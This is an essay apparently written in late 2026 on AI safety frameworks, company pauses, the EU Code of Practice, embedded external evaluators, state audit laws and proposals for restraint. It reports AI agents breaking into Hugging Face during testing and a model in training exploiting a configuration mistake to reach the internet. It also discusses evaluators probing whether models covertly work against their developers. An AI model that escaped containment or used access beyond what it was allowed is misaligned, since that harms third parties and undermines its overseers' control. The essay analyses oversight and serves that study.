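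The timing of the new policy also looks bad. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". The new policy has a higher threshold for automated research. However, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and the new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

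### When must Anthropic still delay?

The new policy commits Anthropic to delaying its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until its lead is gone. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it must wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

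This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which would probably be the most dangerous situation of all. Anthropic's policy does not promise a delay in that case, and the company says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. It must also admit in its Risk Reports when it thinks the absolute risk is high, and its board and an independent trust must approve a decision to proceed if the case for it relies heavily on what rivals are doing.

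Whether a pause by one company would reduce risk depends on how the others respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe and a careless one adds 3, for a total of 4. If the careful company pauses, it removes its own point, but the careless one might then add more because it has fewer safety methods to copy or less pressure to behave well. The pause reduces the total risk as long as the careless company's share stays below 4 points.

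Nobody has measured this effect, and a company that wants to continue has an incentive to believe it is large. Anthropic's chief executive has also argued for the opposite effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy Anthropic's good practices because they want to hire the same people. If that is right, some rivals might also copy a pause. They might not, because a pause is a much bigger sacrifice than most good practices, but a company can't consistently cite imitation as a reason to continue and then ignore it when considering a pause.

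GovAI cautiously supports Anthropic's rewrite of its framework, because it prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments that the company won't keep. That is a good argument, but it isn't evidence that the old commitment was impossible to keep, since Anthropic gave it up before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

### Moving the thresholds

Competition can also affect a framework through its details. Anthropic's record of changes gives a reason for each one:

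| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It doubled the longest interval between full evaluations from three months to six. | Frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough testing. |
| October 2024 | It stopped requiring stronger safeguards automatically for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own. | It no longer thought that this ability, at the level it had described, was dangerous enough. |
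| May 2025 | It excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security standard had to stop. | The main dangers didn't depend on employees stealing a model. |
| July 2026 | It decided that AI research would not cross the threshold if AI only made up for a slowdown from other causes. | It wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement. |

Each of these reasons is plausible. The 2024 revision also followed a review in which Anthropic admitted small breaches, including an evaluation that was three days late. But these changes all made the policy easier to satisfy, and the one in May 2025 came eight days before Anthropic first put that security standard into effect. Other revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its independent trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

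The threshold for automated research is the best test of whether a company will admit to crossing a threshold it set itself. One way to cross Anthropic's is for AI progress to become twice as fast, plausibly because of AI's own contributions, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

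METR published this on 5 November with a longer study. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expects to build.

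This episode supports the companies' defenders. Before 2023 no AI company had published a threshold, so METR would have had nothing to compare the evidence with and Anthropic would have had nothing to admit. The admission may also have hurt Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. People outside Anthropic and METR still can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the findings that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic removed them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

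Meeting the threshold also did not oblige Anthropic to stop. It would have to delay only in the two situations described above. With OpenAI so close behind, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up.

### What the companies did in 2026

In 2026, the companies held back more often than they probably would have if the frameworks had only been a cover for racing. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A week after that incident, news came that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic halted some evaluations in the summer after its models broke into other organisations' systems.

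The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic announced further delays on 30 November. The company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had recently paused general releases of new frontier models. The extra time helped its staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the postponement. The timing was awkward because the company had gone public that month and its shares had briefly fallen below their initial price.

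These decisions delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money. They are good evidence that people inside both companies take the risks seriously, and in late 2026 Anthropic was more cautious than its policy seems to require. But the frameworks only partly explain the decisions. OpenAI paused after incidents had already shown that its controls had failed. Anthropic postponed voluntarily and will proceed when it is satisfied with its own progress. Without a binding commitment, a company that chooses to slow down can speed up again whenever it wants.

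Competition still affects how far Anthropic will go alone. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen later. Its policy likewise sets one standard for the industry and a lower one for Anthropic until others join. The 14-day wait is more than Anthropic required of itself before, but it is far too short by Amodei's own estimate.

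OpenAI, by contrast, may be moving towards firmer conditions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". Unless it becomes a rule that training can't continue without an adequate safety case, this aspiration doesn't restore the kind of condition that Anthropic dropped. Even under such a rule, OpenAI would judge whether its own case was adequate.

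Some people think both companies' standards are too low, even if the companies follow them faithfully. Amodei writes that risks can never be "precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that careful operations may not be enough for much more capable systems. Amodei doesn't specify what evidence would change his mind, so outsiders can't tell whether his promise to stop is firmer than the one Anthropic withdrew.

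According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety and citing 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control. A court has yet to rule on his claims.

### The European rule on accepting risk

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. For the most capable models, the Code covers four kinds of severe risk: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

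For each of these, a company must define measurable levels of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must explain why risk at a given level is acceptable and leave a safety margin for mistakes in its tests and for safeguards that fail. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must reduce them, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and assess them again before proceeding.

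As written, the Code therefore contains the "only if" condition that Anthropic removed from its own policy. An outside body, the European Commission, can also question a company's reasoning and, under the AI Act, impose fines. But the company still proposes the risk levels and initially decides what is acceptable. A company that set a high risk tolerance and justified it persuasively might satisfy the Code more easily than one that set a strict limit and sometimes exceeded it.

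Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Code and California's law, and said that its Preparedness Framework goes beyond what the law requires. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, in a list of complaints that Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker document of this kind, with nothing binding on models that it uses only internally. He also complains about the February rewrite. If he is right about the compliance document, the promises that regulators can enforce are weaker than the ones Anthropic can change with its board's agreement.

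The hardest case for the Code, which has not yet come up, is a company that considers the industry's total risk unacceptable but its own contribution small. Anthropic's policy allows the company to go ahead on those grounds if its board approves. The Code concerns risks from the company's own model, so a lawyer could try the argument Koessler and colleagues warned about, that a model adds little risk when rivals' models are just as dangerous.

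## What would change in research and institutions, and what would be lost?

A company's safety framework does not restrain other developers that have no framework. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, made a broader version of this point in a 2025 essay that described AI safety as a "neverending institutional challenge". He thinks the field puts too much effort into making models do what their operators want, and too little into building institutions that could restrain the operators.

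### Why better alignment may not be enough

Casper compares AI with nuclear technology. Engineers have practically solved what he calls the nuclear alignment problem, since power plants reliably produce electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities when somebody wants them to. Nuclear war is still a danger because of what governments might do, and better bomb design can't remove that danger. Similarly, he argues, alignment would be enough for safety only if the combined effects of many systems caused no catastrophe and everyone in control of AI were benevolent and responsible. He expects AI to spread as earlier technologies did, so some of those people will almost certainly be malicious or reckless.

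The comparison works well for misuse, where an AI causes harm by doing what it is told. It works less well for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, because OpenAI's staff hadn't wanted their agents to attack anyone. Unlike an AI agent, a bomb doesn't try to escape containment. In the discussion under his essay, Casper wrote that people were more likely than not already good enough at alignment to be safe, but the incidents of 2026 count against that guess.

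Judging by the history of wars and engineering disasters, Casper also thinks that if an AI catastrophe happens, the people who cause it are very unlikely to have been following the best safety practices of their time. He may be right, but best practice could still be inadequate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 19 careless developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade, and one careful developer has a 2% chance. The careful developer would account for only about 2% of the total risk, mainly because there are so many careless ones, but its own 2% chance of causing a catastrophe would still be terrible. Investigators can also nearly always find a broken rule after a disaster, which makes best practice look safer than it is.

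Casper's priorities are to strengthen governments' ability to deal with AI, make companies more transparent and accountable, and prepare for disasters. AI companies describe the danger as a technical problem, which he considers convenient for them because the aligned systems they propose to build could earn them trillions of dollars.

### Resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage. For instance, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rather improve email filters, browsers and staff training than rely on the model to refuse.

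Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would help whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. They propose that governments protect the free press and whistleblowers, hire technical experts, set up early warning systems and require companies to report incidents. They also favour releasing powerful models openly, so that defenders everywhere can use them, but admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

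They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. They think this partly because organisations give a system important work only after it has behaved well in less important work. If somebody told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. The July incident counts against this argument, because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company during a test, which should have been the harmless stage. But it supports the advice about defences, since better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents whatever their aims.

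In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify strict limits on what companies may release. They answer that automated tools have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, they say, and defenders had an advantage because they had deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such transitions can be rough, and that in the internet's early years 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

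They also explain why governments neglect resilience. The American president can restrict a model with a single order, but resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies to act together, which the federal government is bad at organising. This is a serious problem for the management view because its top priority is the work governments find hardest.

### What gains and loses priority

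If alignment has no end point, people should spend their money and attention differently:

| Work | Priority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Higher | Some faults appear only in use, and other companies can learn from them. |
| Monitoring after release | Higher | New users and tasks create cases that no test covered. |
| Outside evaluation during development | Higher | Models can do harm before release, and companies have reasons to judge themselves kindly. |
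| Helping society adapt | Higher | Stronger defences limit the damage from any model, including a malicious developer's. |
| One-time certification | Lower | A certificate covers one version, and companies soon replace it. |
| Theory that seeks a permanent guarantee | Lower | A proof covers only the world that its assumptions describe. |
| Theory of what carries over to stronger models | At least as high | Managers need to know which safeguards will fail next. |

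Giving up on a permanent guarantee is a poor reason to cut theoretical research as a whole. Pachocki complains that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, and that lack matters just as much to someone who expects to manage AI indefinitely.

Better evidence about ordinary harm would also help. Narayanan and Kapoor say researchers know strikingly little about how attackers actually use AI. A public database of AI incidents draws on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists didn't hear about or didn't find interesting.

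### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to see most models only shortly before release. An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company, ideally with much the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company monitors all its internal uses of a model, or how its staff respond to an alarm.

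Anthropic gave METR this kind of access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may dispute a redaction in public.

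Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should be independent and own no shares in the company they examine. But Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had objected to such commercial ties in an open letter.

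On 16 November, the company named its own evaluators in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
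- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they have received much less. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, also says that no evaluator can read employees' Slack messages to each other. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it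 doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

Access to staff messages can matter. In July, the leaders of OpenAI's response didn't know what another team had seen in May, and an evaluator who could read both groups' messages might have made the connection.

The engagements are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra in less than two months, so a six-week review may cover only one version of a model. That is reasonable for a trial, but continuing work needs evaluators who stay. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under, which will help readers judge how much to trust a favourable report.

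### Audit laws, incident reports and money

Three American states have passed laws that require parts of this work. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| State | Outside audits | Reports of critical incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California | Voluntary | Within 15 days, since January 2026 |
| Illinois | Required from 2027 | Required from 2027 |
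| New York | Only proposed | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 |

*Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that the Illinois audits must be annual and independent. California regulates auditors but doesn't require companies to hire one, though an audit may reduce a company's liability if its AI causes harm. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors will have to register with the state from 2029 and may not evaluate their own earlier work. Days after signing these laws, the governor ordered officials to speed up parts of them and to consider placing auditors inside AI companies.

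New York's RAISE Act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so even a repeat violation would cost the smallest of these companies at most 0.6% of a year's revenue. A new bill would make the fines daily, so the fine for a repeat violation could reach $90 million over 30 days, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The bill would also require annual outside audits and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out.

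A reporting deadline helps only if somebody recognises that an incident is critical. The OpenAI staff who saw no reason to stop the tests in June might well have decided that a law on critical incidents didn't apply. A confidential reporting system like aviation's would also collect reports of early warning signs, such as the agents' message board.

Public funding is small compared with the companies' budgets. New York has opened a centre to evaluate advanced AI independently, with $55 million in donations and capital. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. At that rate, either company would spend $55 million in less than four months, although the companies decide for themselves what counts as safety.

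### Somebody has to invent the best practice

One reader of Casper's essay, who works on technical alignment, feared that its approach would neglect the methods that institutions are supposed to enforce. The reader compared these methods to biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the strictest standard for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The reader complained that a laboratory in Wuhan was studying potential pandemic viruses under much weaker level 2 precautions, but thought it absurd to conclude that inventing BSL-4 had been a waste of time. In the reader's view, some people should make the best precautions cheaper and easier to use, while others press laboratories to adopt them or argue against doing the research at all.

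Casper replied that he was glad BSL-4 exists and wasn't against alignment research. He complained that leading AI companies and their allies give it more attention than its usefulness deserves. He added that progress in alignment speeds up AI development and makes misuse more dangerous.

The reader has the better argument, because institutions can only require what someone knows how to do. An inspector today can check whether a company monitors its agents, but can't demand a method that guarantees an agent will stay within its limits, because nobody has one. Casper's warning about side effects is still a good reason to choose some alignment projects over others.

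The two kinds of safety work also needn't compete much for people. Tom's Guide cites a film, *The AI Doc*, which puts the number of people working on artificial general intelligence at more than 20,000 and the number focused on AI safety at fewer than 200. These counts depend heavily on who is included. But even if 2,000 people focused on safety, both kinds of work could grow by recruiting from those working on artificial general intelligence.

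### Could the task end within decades?

Another of Casper's readers objected to the word "neverending". This reader expects a pivotal period of a few decades at most, after which humanity will hand control to a much more capable successor. The successor might be AI systems, a civilisation that relies on them, or people with enhanced intelligence. The reader argued that most of today's institutional problems are failures to coordinate, which smarter beings could overcome. On this view, the task is finite for people alive now, and much of it is technical, because they have to make sure the successor shares their preferences about the future.

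Casper thought this view depended on normal institutions losing control and a small regime taking over the world. He considered that unlikely and warned that people can use the idea to justify harmful actions. The reader denied wanting any of this, and meant only that institutions would have to change, as they did when democracy and the internet arrived.

In *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, a post about transformative AI, Casper agrees that things can go well only if the period of acute risk eventually ends. He thinks ending it would take a benevolent, stable regime that has exclusive control of the technology and succeeds at alignment, which may be very difficult to establish. This view is compatible with his essay but makes it bleaker. If only a monopoly could end the danger and a monopoly is unlikely, people should plan for the danger to last.

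The finite view is coherent. The essay *alignment is infinite* implies that the successors would face endless problems of their own, but we would no longer have to solve them. Still, the finite view changes little about what people should do next year. A company that released a new model every two months would release 120 in 20 years, and somebody would have to test each one. The handover would also be a critical try.

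The length of the transition matters more for slow projects. California's register of auditors opens in 2029, which would be early in a 30-year transition but might be too late in a three-year one.

### When would a halt end?

MIRI, which Nate Soares heads, wants governments to stop developers from building more advanced AI. Carlsmith describes a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for a treaty aimed purely at stopping further progress, which the United States and China would join voluntarily. He also quotes a 2024 statement that Soares and Yudkowsky don't think humans should attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability. They would have humanity enhance its own intelligence first, so that smarter humans could work out alignment.

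A pause until alignment is solved can end only if alignment has a solution. If it has none, the pause becomes a permanent ban, which nobody has argued for. Some supporters would accept a permanent ban, but the rest need a condition for ending the pause that people could meet.

Carlsmith says advocates of restraint sometimes ask for a formal proof of safety, or an extremely broad consensus, before ending a halt. He thinks such high standards are a mistake, because a halt stops being worthwhile once other threats to humanity add more risk each year than the delay removes.

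A halt might also collapse before anyone meets its condition. Governments can watch chip factories and data centres, but it is much harder to watch people improving algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developers stopped and a secret project had a fraction *f* of their computing power, the project would catch up after about

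8 × log₂(1/*f*) months.

That is about 27 months with a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and about 53 months with a hundredth. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a halt, so these figures may be too low. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of a pause lasting at least a few years, but he has serious doubts about one lasting decades. This is a problem for the plan to enhance human intelligence, since he expects most biological methods to take more than ten years.

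### Restraint at every level

Carlsmith wants restraint to work like a responsible scaling policy, in which developers must meet a safety standard at each new level of capability and nobody assumes that alignment has been solved once and for all. Developers should realistically be able to meet each standard, and the time gained through restraint should go largely to alignment research, much of it done by AI systems.

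This combines the two views. Checking continues as long as development does, as the management view requires, but developers also face a definite test that can stop them. Carlsmith still hopes people will eventually solve alignment in his sense, and thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

Within one country, the institutions would look familiar. A company would submit a safety case to a neutral regulator and could not legally proceed without approval. The regulator wouldn't need to build AI, just as the FAA approves airliners without making any. Between rival countries this is much harder, because inspectors would have to see a country's most valuable secrets and might pass them on. A single dominant country could enforce restraint instead, but Carlsmith worries about giving anyone that much power.

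He is more hopeful about whether rivals could want to cooperate. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it alone rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if only its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose it values a future that it leads at 100, one that its rival leads at 50, a shared one at 75 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. (The values and the last assumption are invented.)

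| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 67.5 | 20 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 35 |

Each country does best by doing what its rival does. Both can safely wait if each expects the other to wait, but they will race if each expects a race. A government that publicly insists its rival will never cooperate may therefore cause the race it fears. This assumes that both governments believe the danger is real. A government that thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero would race whatever its rival did.

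The weakest part of Carlsmith's proposal is that he would let the standards change if projects without approval were catching up. That may be sensible, but it resembles the reasoning Anthropic used when it withdrew its promise to pause. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself.) A regulator should at least have to announce and explain such a change before any developer benefits from it.

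### Ambition and tests of failure

People who stop looking for a solution may also settle for less than they could achieve. One of Casper's readers found his picture of an endless struggle plausible but felt "kind of exhausted at the prospect". A field that expects only to keep risks down might stop funding long shots that could make much of the management unnecessary, such as a reliable way to read a model's intentions. It doesn't have to, since aircraft engineers eliminated whole causes of accidents, such as the Comet's square windows, without ever expecting to finish making flight safe.

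Losing a clear test of failure would be worse. Researchers who promise to solve alignment can visibly fail, but a company that promises to manage risk can describe almost any accident as part of a continuing process. People can avoid this by deciding in advance what counts as failure. For example, a company that predicts its agents' failure rates before training could agree to stop if an outside evaluator finds twice the predicted rate.

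Casper's institutions need tests too, because a government can spend money on their capacity for years without finding out whether it has helped. Every year, the government could stage a mock escape by AI agents and give its regulator 72 hours to identify the company responsible and have the system shut down. The fixed deadline would make a failure obvious to everyone.
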